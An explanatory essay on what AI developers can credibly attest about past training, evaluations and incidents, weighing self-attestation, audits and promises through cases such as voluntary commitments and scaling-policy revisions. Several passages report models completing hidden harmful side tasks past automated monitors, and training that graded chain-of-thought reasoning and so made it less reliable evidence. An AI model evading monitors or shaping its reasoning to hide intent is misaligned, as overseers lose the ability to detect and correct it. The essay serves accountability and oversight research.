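# What AI developers can credibly attest about their past training data, evaluations and incidents

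## What developers state about their past, and the terms needed to judge it

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about their own work: what they trained a model on, which tests they ran, what went wrong, and how they mean to behave in future. Four sentences stand for most of it:

- "This model was not trained on customer data."
- "We ran this test before release."
- "We found no other incident."
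- "We will not release a model without safeguards."

The sentences about data, tests and incidents are attestations. An attestation is a statement by an identifiable party that something did or did not happen, made so that others can rely on it. The sentence about safeguards is a commitment, or a promise about future conduct.

Real statements about training data are longer and more guarded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model the American company released in July 2026, lists the training material as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. The list does not include customer conversations. But the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of training content, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) states that the company did use data from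 user interactions to train the model. It adds that chats and coding sessions may go into training when a user sends feedback or otherwise allows it. Both documents may well be accurate, but a reader who took the omission in the *System Card* for a denial would have formed a false belief.

In the same system card, Anthropic claims to have tested before release, presenting its results as "pre-deployment evaluations". In a later post about incidents, Anthropic describes a search through roughly 481 million stored records of model runs. The search turned up the four security incidents that the company already knew of and "found no other cases of similar or worse severity", which is narrower than a claim that there were no others. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies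 promised to assess the risks of their models, including, "as appropriate", before and during training.

Promises have tended to get more attention than statements about the past. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists six sample claims of the sort that developers make and outsiders would like to check, and none is about the past. Five are promises about what "we will" do, and the sixth is about whether a company's cloud services are secure now.

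### Who relies on these statements

Brundage and colleagues also listed what different people would want to know. A user with sensitive documents to translate wants to know whether the service is as private as its maker claims. A regulator wants to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car accident. A developer wants to know whether its competitors follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead, because that affects how careful it can be without falling behind.

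Investors and insurers have money at stake, and courts get involved after something has gone wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect that a company that relied on independent checks before deploying a model could later cite those checks as evidence of reasonable care.

Often these people have only the developer's own account. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents in its testing in July 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler briefed organisations that deploy AI agents (AI systems that take actions with software tools). The briefing repeats Anthropic's figures of 141,006 test runs reviewed and six affected runs across three incidents. It includes a lawyer's commentary but no independent count.

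A self-attestation is an attestation that nobody outside the developer has checked. Much of a typical system card is self-attestation. Anthropic, for example, notes that it ran most of its Opus 5 evaluations in-house. A verifier is whoever checks an attestation, such as an auditor, a regulator, a court or an outside researcher. According to Brundage and colleagues, the developer knows the most about its own systems but has an interest in the answer, while outsiders may have no such interest but usually lack the access they need to check.

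NTIA, the US federal agency that advises on telecommunications policy, holds in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who put AI systems into the world should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. It discusses certification as one way to do this, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. A certificate is itself an attestation by the verifier, and its value depends on how independent the verifier was and how much it was able to see.

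### How developers make and test a model

To train a model, developers collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and unwanted content, and feed the result to a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

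Training produces a file of weights. The file has no index of the documents used to train the model, so finding out what went into it depends largely on the developer's own lists and logs. Developers also save copies of the weights during training. These checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots") show what the model was like partway through.

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may draw on people's preferences between answers, or it may be another AI model or a program that checks a sum or runs code.

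Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it answered that it was a coffee bean.

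Developers watch a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports testing whether a model could carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the reasoning was hidden, it succeeded 6% of the time on one test, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time.

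So it matters what the grader read during training. If it scored the reasoning as well as the answer, the model may have learned to produce reasoning that scores well, which makes the reasoning less reliable evidence for a monitor. One developer published an account of accidentally grading chains of thought, and the safety research group Redwood Research acted as verifier. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is chain of thought and RL is reinforcement learning) notes that the developer shared the post early and changed it to address the group's most important criticisms.

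A transcript is the stored record of one model run, including its messages, reasoning and tool use. Training, testing and ordinary use all produce transcripts, and these are the main records a developer can search to find out whether something went wrong earlier.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers report evaluations in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release. The statement "We ran this test" doesn't identify which version of the model was tested. A developer may have checkpoints saved on different dates, and Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshot with safeguards included, unless otherwise specified.

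A developer can truthfully attest that a test took place without explaining what its result means. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish results but usually fail to explain why those results indicate safety, especially for biological and cyber risks.

### Hashes

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Under the widely used formula SHA-256, the word "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 that begin 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

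Publishing a file's hash lets a developer commit to the file's contents without showing them to anyone. Suppose the developer finishes a test on 1 March, packs the transcripts into one file and publishes its hash the same day. In June an auditor receives the file under a confidentiality agreement and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the auditor has the file that existed on 1 March, because deleting even one line would have changed the hash.

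*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to a whole training run. The developer records the dataset versions, code, software environment, random seeds and training logs, signs the record, and binds it to the hash of the finished model. A customer can then confirm that the claims belong to the exact file they downloaded, not another with the same name. Software engineers often use "attestation" in this narrower sense, to mean a signed record attached to a file.

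A hash does not show that a record is true, because a developer could hash an invented log, or hash one list of datasets and train on another. Checking the record against what happened requires evidence about the computation itself. This evidence could come from trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated parts of a computer that can sign a report of which code and data they ran) or zero-knowledge proofs (mathematical proofs that a computation ran as claimed, without revealing its private inputs).

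### Reliability, verifiability and coercion

Three tests apply to attestations and commitments alike. Reliability is how much more likely a party is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false:

reliability = P(statement made | true) / P(statement made | false)

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on her data. A denial would be published by 95% of developers that kept such data out and, because nobody checks, by 60% of those that used it. The ratio of these rates is about 1.6, so reading the denial should raise her confidence that her data was not used to about 61%. If fear of a lawsuit cut the 60% to 5%, the ratio would be 19, and the same denial should raise her confidence to 95%. For a commitment, the ratio compares companies that will keep the promise with companies that will not.

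Verifiability means whether someone who does not trust the developer could find a statement false, and how much effort that would take. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues call a verifiable claim, a falsifiable statement on which evidence and argument can bear. The effort varies enormously, even within one paragraph of a system card. Anthropic states that its web crawler, ClaudeBot, identifies itself and does not access pages that require a sign-in. A website owner can search the site's access logs for violations under that name in an afternoon. The same paragraph mentions "private datasets", and an outsider would need Anthropic's files or somebody's testimony to learn what they contain. A statement can be reliable without being verifiable if the speaker has other reasons not to lie.

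Coercion is pressure that makes a party speak, stay silent or promise against its own judgement. It can come from a government, a large customer or an investor, or from inside the company. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time. The company's statement may then misrepresent what its own experts think, and an outsider who asks only whether the company is honest will miss this. But outside pressure does not always make statements less accurate. The European form included a direct question about user data, and Anthropic's answer gave information that was missing from the list in its system card.

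### Past facts and promises

A developer cannot change a past fact, such as whether customer data went into a training run. The event may have left records, including dataset lists, logs, checkpoints and transcripts, or it may have left none because someone deleted the logs or never kept any.

A company's knowledge of its past can change. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported three incidents, and the count had risen to four by the time of the wider search. In the July post, Anthropic presented the findings as its current understanding and promised an update if any details changed. The post therefore combines an attestation with a commitment, as published statements often do.

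No one can check whether a developer has kept a promise until it is due. An outsider can ask today whether the developer has hired the staff or written the plan, but no record can show whether it will release a model without safeguards next year. The developer can change its mind before then, as some AI developers have done.

Once a promise comes due, checking whether it was kept means examining the past. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. Its example is a set of states that want powerful models to go into wide use only after someone has evaluated the risks and judged them manageable. The rule concerns future releases, but an inspector enforcing it has to examine a release that has already happened and ask whether the evaluation came first.

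## Choosing between a statement about the past and a promise

A hospital that wants to use an AI model on its patient notes might ask the developer about privacy. The developer could answer "we did not train on earlier customers' records" or "we will not train on yours". The hospital probably cares more about the promise, because it covers the hospital's own notes, but only the statement about earlier customers can be checked today.

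A false attestation requires a lie or a mistake, but a developer may break a promise it made sincerely because it later runs short of money, replaces its chief executive or falls behind a competitor. Many developers that will break a promise do not know it yet, so they make it about as readily as those that will keep it. Suppose 90% of future keepers and 80% of future breakers would make the same promise. Its reliability, the ratio of those two rates, is then about 1.1, and a hospital that was 50% confident the developer would do what it promised should become about 53% confident. A penalty would discourage false attestations and give developers a further reason to keep their promises.

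A promise can be easier to verify than a statement about the past, once it has fallen due and if the promised act is public. Anyone can see whether a company published a report it had promised, but very few people can check its claim that it kept a dataset out of a training run two years ago.

Pressure can lead a developer to distort its account of its past, but surviving logs or former employees may later provide evidence against it. Pressure on a promise can change what the developer later does. If a competitor, an investor or a government persuades the developer to revise the promise, the developer can keep the revised version and still do what the original ruled out.

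| Form | Reliability | Verifiability | Exposure to coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Depends on the developer's honesty, its records and the price of a false statement | Low, unless outsiders hold evidence of their own | Managers can press staff to soften or narrow the wording |
| Audited attestation | Higher, if the auditor is independent and saw the relevant records | Readers can question the auditor but can rarely repeat the audit | The developer can press the auditor through payment, access and deadlines |
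| Unilateral promise | Low where keeping it would mean losing ground to competitors | None until it falls due, then good if the promised act is public | High: the developer can revise it alone, so anyone with influence over the developer can push for that |
| Joint promise | Higher, if each signatory expects the others to keep it | As for a unilateral promise, though signatories also have a reason to watch each other | Less pressure from competitors that signed, but the government that arranged it may want changes |
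| Legally binding promise | Highest, if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it | A court or regulator can demand records | The developer cannot drop it alone, but a government can change the law or choose when to enforce it |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments, which included red-teaming their models (deliberately trying to make them misbehave), protecting model weights from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.

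Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, giving 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of the researchers separately scored every pair, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, one commitment included the phrase "advancing privacy", but the White House had not explained what would count as doing so.

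The average score was 54% in the conference paper's abstract and 53% in the longer version's. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 at zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores reported beside it cannot average more than about 17%.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

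A zero meant that the scorers had found no sufficient public evidence. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had published nothing about it, and the companies had promised to publish information only in the commitment on public reporting. So the scores measure how well companies attested to keeping their promises, which may differ a good deal from how well they kept them. The gap is probably widest for weight security, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences in detail. But Wang and colleagues point out that even there, at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure was evidently possible.

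Some scores were too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms keeps some child exploitation from being detected.

The scores also don't show that the promises changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* raised this doubt in late 2024, when its reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments under the incoming Trump administration. Only some said explicitly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

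### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures.

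On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to GovAI, its main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down while others did not.

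Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the policy's higher requirements on its own. A summary of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that concluded that robust protection of model weights against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to pause because it lacked a safeguard that no company could build. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces hard commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals with publicly graded progress.

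Critics and defenders disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. In a personal essay, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had given up its freedom to change course.

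A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited an older description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its work "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The reader granted that the passage did not explicitly promise that a company would pause alone, but thought it would be strange to read into it an exception for cases where competitors kept going. Others treated the change as a matter of trust. One critic, quoted in the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, would have felt "pretty betrayed" if they had ever placed the slightest faith in the policy.

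The text allowed revision, as the defenders say, but that is a weak defence of the pledge's value to anyone who relied on it. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage, which happens mainly because competitors keep going. Anthropic gave competitors' continued development as its reason for dropping the pledge. The change was at least easy to detect, since anyone could compare the old and new policies on the day the new one came out.

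### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give outsiders similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

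Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would have access comparable to an employee's and could follow models through training and talk to staff. One of their tasks would be to verify that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments. If that works, keeping this promise will make Anthropic's other promises easier to check.

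Accenture was an awkward first choice. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence should require, including that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by businesses. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work, though it thinks pooled or government money should replace this in the long term.

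By mid-October Anthropic had also brought in six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. An Italian news report, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, treats this as Anthropic keeping Amodei's pledge, which seems fair as far as access goes. METR takes no funding from AI companies, so it comes closer than Accenture to what the letter asked for.

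OpenAI moved later and promised less in writing. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study model behaviour. Each receives access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". Apollo, for example, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

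ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI described the agreements as support for a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord does not require employee-level access. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that it is acting on the Accord, even if it falls short of a promise its chief executive made two weeks before the Accord. To check whether a company keeps its word, an outsider has to collect every version of its promises, including those made in interviews and on social media.

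Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, such fear would reduce what evaluators learn, even if the company kept every term of its agreements.

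### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
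3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole and receives the reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it carries no penalties and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

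A joint promise could in principle address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because competitors would accept the same burden. The Accord does little to address that objection. Its four layers concern monitoring and oversight, and none requires a company to slow down or withhold a model. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, and no developer from outside the United States took part.

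The Accord also had no dates when it was signed, so for two months nobody could have shown that a company had broken it. On 3 December the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and accepted some deadlines, which *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) lists. (By then the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.) By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance.

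Some of these deadlines would be easier to show a company had missed than others. Whether it has an auditor under contract on 31 December is a yes-or-no question, but it is much harder to show that its standards fall short of a "minimum" while the companies are still deciding what the minimum is. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no deadline for completing an audit and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

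Hiring an evaluator also doesn't ensure a thorough evaluation. Before the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed to assess its biological capabilities in five business days and then received four, NPR reported. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A company could do the same under the Accord and truthfully report that it had hired an external evaluator on time.

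### The case for promises

Despite this record, promises are still useful, because a statement about the past comes too late to prevent what it describes. A hospital that accepted only such statements would learn only after training was over that a developer had used its notes, and removing their influence from the weights would then be difficult. To prevent this, the hospital needs a promise, preferably in a contract.

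Promises also let companies act together. A developer may be willing to delay a risky model only if its competitors delay theirs, and they can't arrange this through statements about their past conduct. A promise also gives later attestations something to refer to. "We followed our safety policy" is informative only if the company had already written down a policy that it could have failed to follow.

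Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a precise goal and say what evidence would show that a company had met it. This would make commitments much easier to score, but also riskier for companies to make. Anthropic's pledge to pause was specific enough that people noticed when it disappeared, and Anthropic faced accusations of betrayal that a developer with no such pledge could not have faced. After seeing this, a legal department may prefer a vague promise such as "we take privacy seriously" to a specific one such as "we delete customer logs after 30 days".

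It is unclear how strong this effect is. The scoring study was not designed to measure it, and Anthropic gave other reasons for moving from hard commitments to graded goals. The Accord's signatories did the opposite in December, when they added dates to promises that had none. Still, anyone who tracks compliance could reduce the risk by judging a company less harshly for revising a promise openly, with notice and reasons, than for breaking one in secret. They could also give no credit for promises too vague to break. In the White House study, vague commitments often earned points because the researchers credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard.

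### Making a promise checkable at fixed intervals

Some promises have no end date, such as a promise to keep something for as long as the company exists, so an outsider can never declare them kept. The remedy is for the developer to state at fixed intervals that it has kept the promise so far. Each statement is an attestation about a period that has ended, and everyone can see when one is missing. A developer that has quietly stopped complying must then either skip a statement or lie about the past. Wang and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which companies publish a report six months after making a commitment and list what they did about each part of it.

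For one kind of promise, a mathematical proof can replace most of the trust in these reports. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that it would not delete the weights of any model it had released for as long as the company exists. Without some check, a developer could delete an old model and nobody outside would know. One proposal is for developers to publish periodic proofs of retention, using a technique called proof of retrievability. A version of it could work like this:

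1. When the developer archives a model, it divides the file into many small blocks and publicly registers a fingerprint that covers all of them.
2. At each interval, an unpredictable public source of random numbers selects a few hundred blocks.
3. The developer publishes a short proof that it holds those blocks and that they match the registered fingerprint.
4. Anyone can check the proof without having the file.

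The random selection is essential because the developer cannot prepare for blocks that nobody has chosen yet. If it only had to republish the file's hash each year, it could delete the file and keep the 64-character hash. Publishing the chosen blocks would gradually reveal the weights, so the developer instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it still has those blocks.

Suppose the developer has lost 1% of the blocks and the check selects 460 at random. The chance that every selected block is still there is

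0.99^460 ≈ 0.0098

or just under 1%. A smaller loss could escape the check, so the developer adds redundant data before archiving, which allows it to rebuild the file when only a few blocks are missing. A developer with the whole file can always pass, while one that has lost 1% or more passes less than once in a hundred attempts. The reliability of the statement "we still hold this file" is therefore about 100 or better, compared with 1.6 for the unchecked denial about customer data in the earlier example. Storage is cheap by the standards of the industry. The proposal estimates a few hundred dollars a year for a file of several terabytes, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, which is well under 0.1% of the cost of training the model.

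The high figure applies only to the file behind the fingerprint, and a developer could register and keep a file that doesn't contain a model. Someone independent therefore has to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belongs to a real model. An auditor with access for other purposes could do this without taking a copy. Showing that customers used that same model is harder. The auditor could check the developer's deployment records, or run the archived model on old prompts and compare its answers with saved ones.

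Each proof also covers only the moment of the check. A developer could delete the file the next morning, and outsiders would not find out until the next check, too late to recover it. More frequent checks would reveal the deletion sooner but would not prevent it. A valid proof does not rule out that someone has stolen a copy, or guarantee that anyone will still have the software and hardware to run the model in thirty years.

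Retention suits this method because a developer can prove that it has a file by computing something from it. But most promises that customers and regulators care about are promises not to do something, such as train on a hospital's notes, and no file can prove that a developer kept such a promise. The developer can still attest every quarter that it did not use the notes, but the value of that attestation depends on its wording, starting with whether "use" includes a filtered copy, a summary or synthetic data made from the originals.

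## Wording a statement about the past so that it can be found false

The statement "We did not use customer data to train our models" is vague enough that a developer could defend it against almost any discovery. If a hospital's notes were found in the training files, the developer could reply that a contractor had added them, or that they went into a model it never released. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. A reader could directly verify 21% of the claims using only what the creators had released alongside them. The main obstacles included ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of test procedures and missing access to the context of the tests. The sample is small and the scoring scheme is Chaudhury's own, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

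### When an attestation is evidence

An attestation is evidence if developers are less likely to make it when it is false, which depends partly on its wording. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a rule from professional auditing that both sides must agree on what a claim means before anyone opens the records. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this requirement because it specifies none of these.

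A statement about a trained model should name the model, the period and the activity. A hash identifies the model, and the signed record in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* includes the start and end times of the training run. The activity is harder to specify. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives an example from reports of computing power. If the rules let a developer leave out discarded branches of training and repeated calculations, it can report far less computing power than it used without stating a false number.

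The speaker must also have been able to know whether the statement was true. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic was unaware for a long time that a technical error had let graders read the reasoning of several models during training. A denial from the company during that time would have been sincere but false.

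Whether a statement about the past can be checked depends on whether the records survive and who wrote them. Zhao gives the teaching example of a company that claims a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent outside the company in March. For one email, the server log that should hold the approval is lost. Zhao classes that email as "undecidable", because the approval is missing from the record but may still have happened. Zhao also cites an experiment on a log that an agent's software kept about itself, protected by a hash chain. Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the one before, which can expose later edits but cannot supply an entry that was never written. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

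Someone other than the developer must be able to examine the evidence, which may come from people as well as files. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for a wide range of claims, including those about development practices. They write mainly about treaties between states but think the methods could also serve domestic regulation.

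A false statement has to carry a penalty for the developer, such as a fine or a lost contract. The penalty is a weaker deterrent if the developer can blame an accident. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed hash check does not show whether someone cheated or a machine malfunctioned. A verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement with false alarms. A developer can reduce this problem by attesting separately that it has kept the relevant logs. If a log is missing, that second statement is false, whatever the reason for the loss.

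### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

The effect of a statement on a reader's belief follows from a short formula:

odds after = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. A denial multiplies those odds by its reliability ratio, which is the chance that the developer would issue the denial if it were true, divided by the chance that it would do so if the denial were false. For the unchecked denial in the earlier example, those chances were 95% and 60%, giving a ratio of about 1.6. If a hospital is already 80% confident that a developer kept its notes out of training, that denial raises the odds to about 6.3 to 1 and the hospital's confidence to only about 86%. If checking cuts the 60% to 5%, the odds become 76 to 1 and confidence rises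 to about 99%.

The 60% covers both developers that lie and developers that do not know:

P(statement if false) = (share that know × rate at which they lie) + (share that do not know × rate at which they make the statement)

Suppose that half of the developers that used the notes know it, and a quarter of those lie. The other half do not know, and they make the denial 95% of the time, just as truthful developers do. The total is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.60. With these invented figures, different remedies have quite different effects:

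| Situation | Share that do not know | Rate of lying among those that know | P(statement if false) | Hospital's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50% | 25% | 60% | 86% |
| Penalties stop all lying | 50% | 0% | 47.5% | 89% |
| Developers search their records well | 4% | 25% | 27.8% | 93% |
| Good searches and strong penalties | 4% | 1.25% | 5% | 99% |

Ending all lying would make a denial only about three percentage points more reliable, because an honest developer that has not looked makes the same denial as one that has. With other figures, the remedies would rank differently. But when many developers have not looked, penalties can't make their statements much more reliable unless the penalties also push them to search.

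Checking can also fail because the verifier examines too few claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates auditors who check a few randomly chosen claims from a collection and pass the whole collection if those are true. If one of ten claims is false and the auditor checks five, the collection passes half the time. Adding 70 true claims raises that to 94%. A developer could therefore, even unintentionally, make a doubtful statement less likely to be checked by including it in a long system card full of accurate ones. Auditors can avoid this by starting with the claims that matter most.

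### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

A claim that an event happened needs the least evidence. One authentic record can be enough, such as a dated transcript of a test. Auditors call this type of claim "occurrence" and distinguish it from "completeness", the claim that the records include every event that took place.

A statement that something happened in full as described can be found false if any detail is wrong. Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, described red-teaming of the system that monitors the model. A correction three days later, listed in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), clarified that the red-teaming had covered only one key component of that system. Someone who checked only whether red-teaming took place would have accepted both versions.

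"This never happened" is a universal negative: it covers every occasion on which the thing could have happened. To support it, the developer must search all of those occasions with a method that would have recognised the thing. Random samples help only if the thing is common. Redwood Research estimated that 100 random samples would probably have revealed the grading error, which affected about 8% of training episodes. The chance of missing it would have been

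0.92^100 ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, the same 100 samples would have found it only about 1% of the time, and a developer would need some 30,000 samples for a 95% chance.

Even a complete search of the files cannot settle a claim about the past if the files are incomplete. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a claim that earlier researchers had not separately tested a certain method. Reviewers had the abstracts of four related papers, none of which showed everything the researchers had tried. Both the human and the automated assessment labeled the claim "unverifiable", because a paper can describe a method without mentioning every test of it.

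Some universal negatives concern things nobody can list. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic as concluding that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". No search could cover every tendency a model might have, so this conclusion can be no stronger than Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected a model consistently pursuing bad goals.

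Zhao shows that a single authenticated exception contradicts a claim about every action, while supporting the claim requires evidence about all of them. A developer that says it "never" did something therefore takes a much greater risk if customers or former employees have their own records than if it holds all the records itself.

The claim "this had no effect" is even harder to support, because records show what happened, not what would have happened otherwise. The developer needs to train the model with and without the suspected cause, keeping everything else the same, and compare the results. This is expensive for a large model. According to Redwood Research, when OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of models' reasoning, it repeated the training for one affected model but not for another.

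An experiment also has limited precision. If two versions of a model each pass about half of 1,000 test tasks, the difference between their scores is uncertain by about 4.4 percentage points either way, so a real drop of one point could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the uncertainty to one point would take about 19,000 tasks per version. The result would also apply only to what the tasks measure. An experiment can therefore support the claim "We found no change larger than five points on this test", but not a claim of "no effect" that doesn't limit the size and kind of effect.

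### What the usual qualifiers remove

Facts a company didn't know can't make a statement qualified by "to our knowledge" false, so a company that never looked can make the statement truthfully. "Our" might also mean all its staff or only the lawyer who wrote the sentence. The phrase is honest when the company says whom it asked and what it searched, although the statement then hardly needs it.

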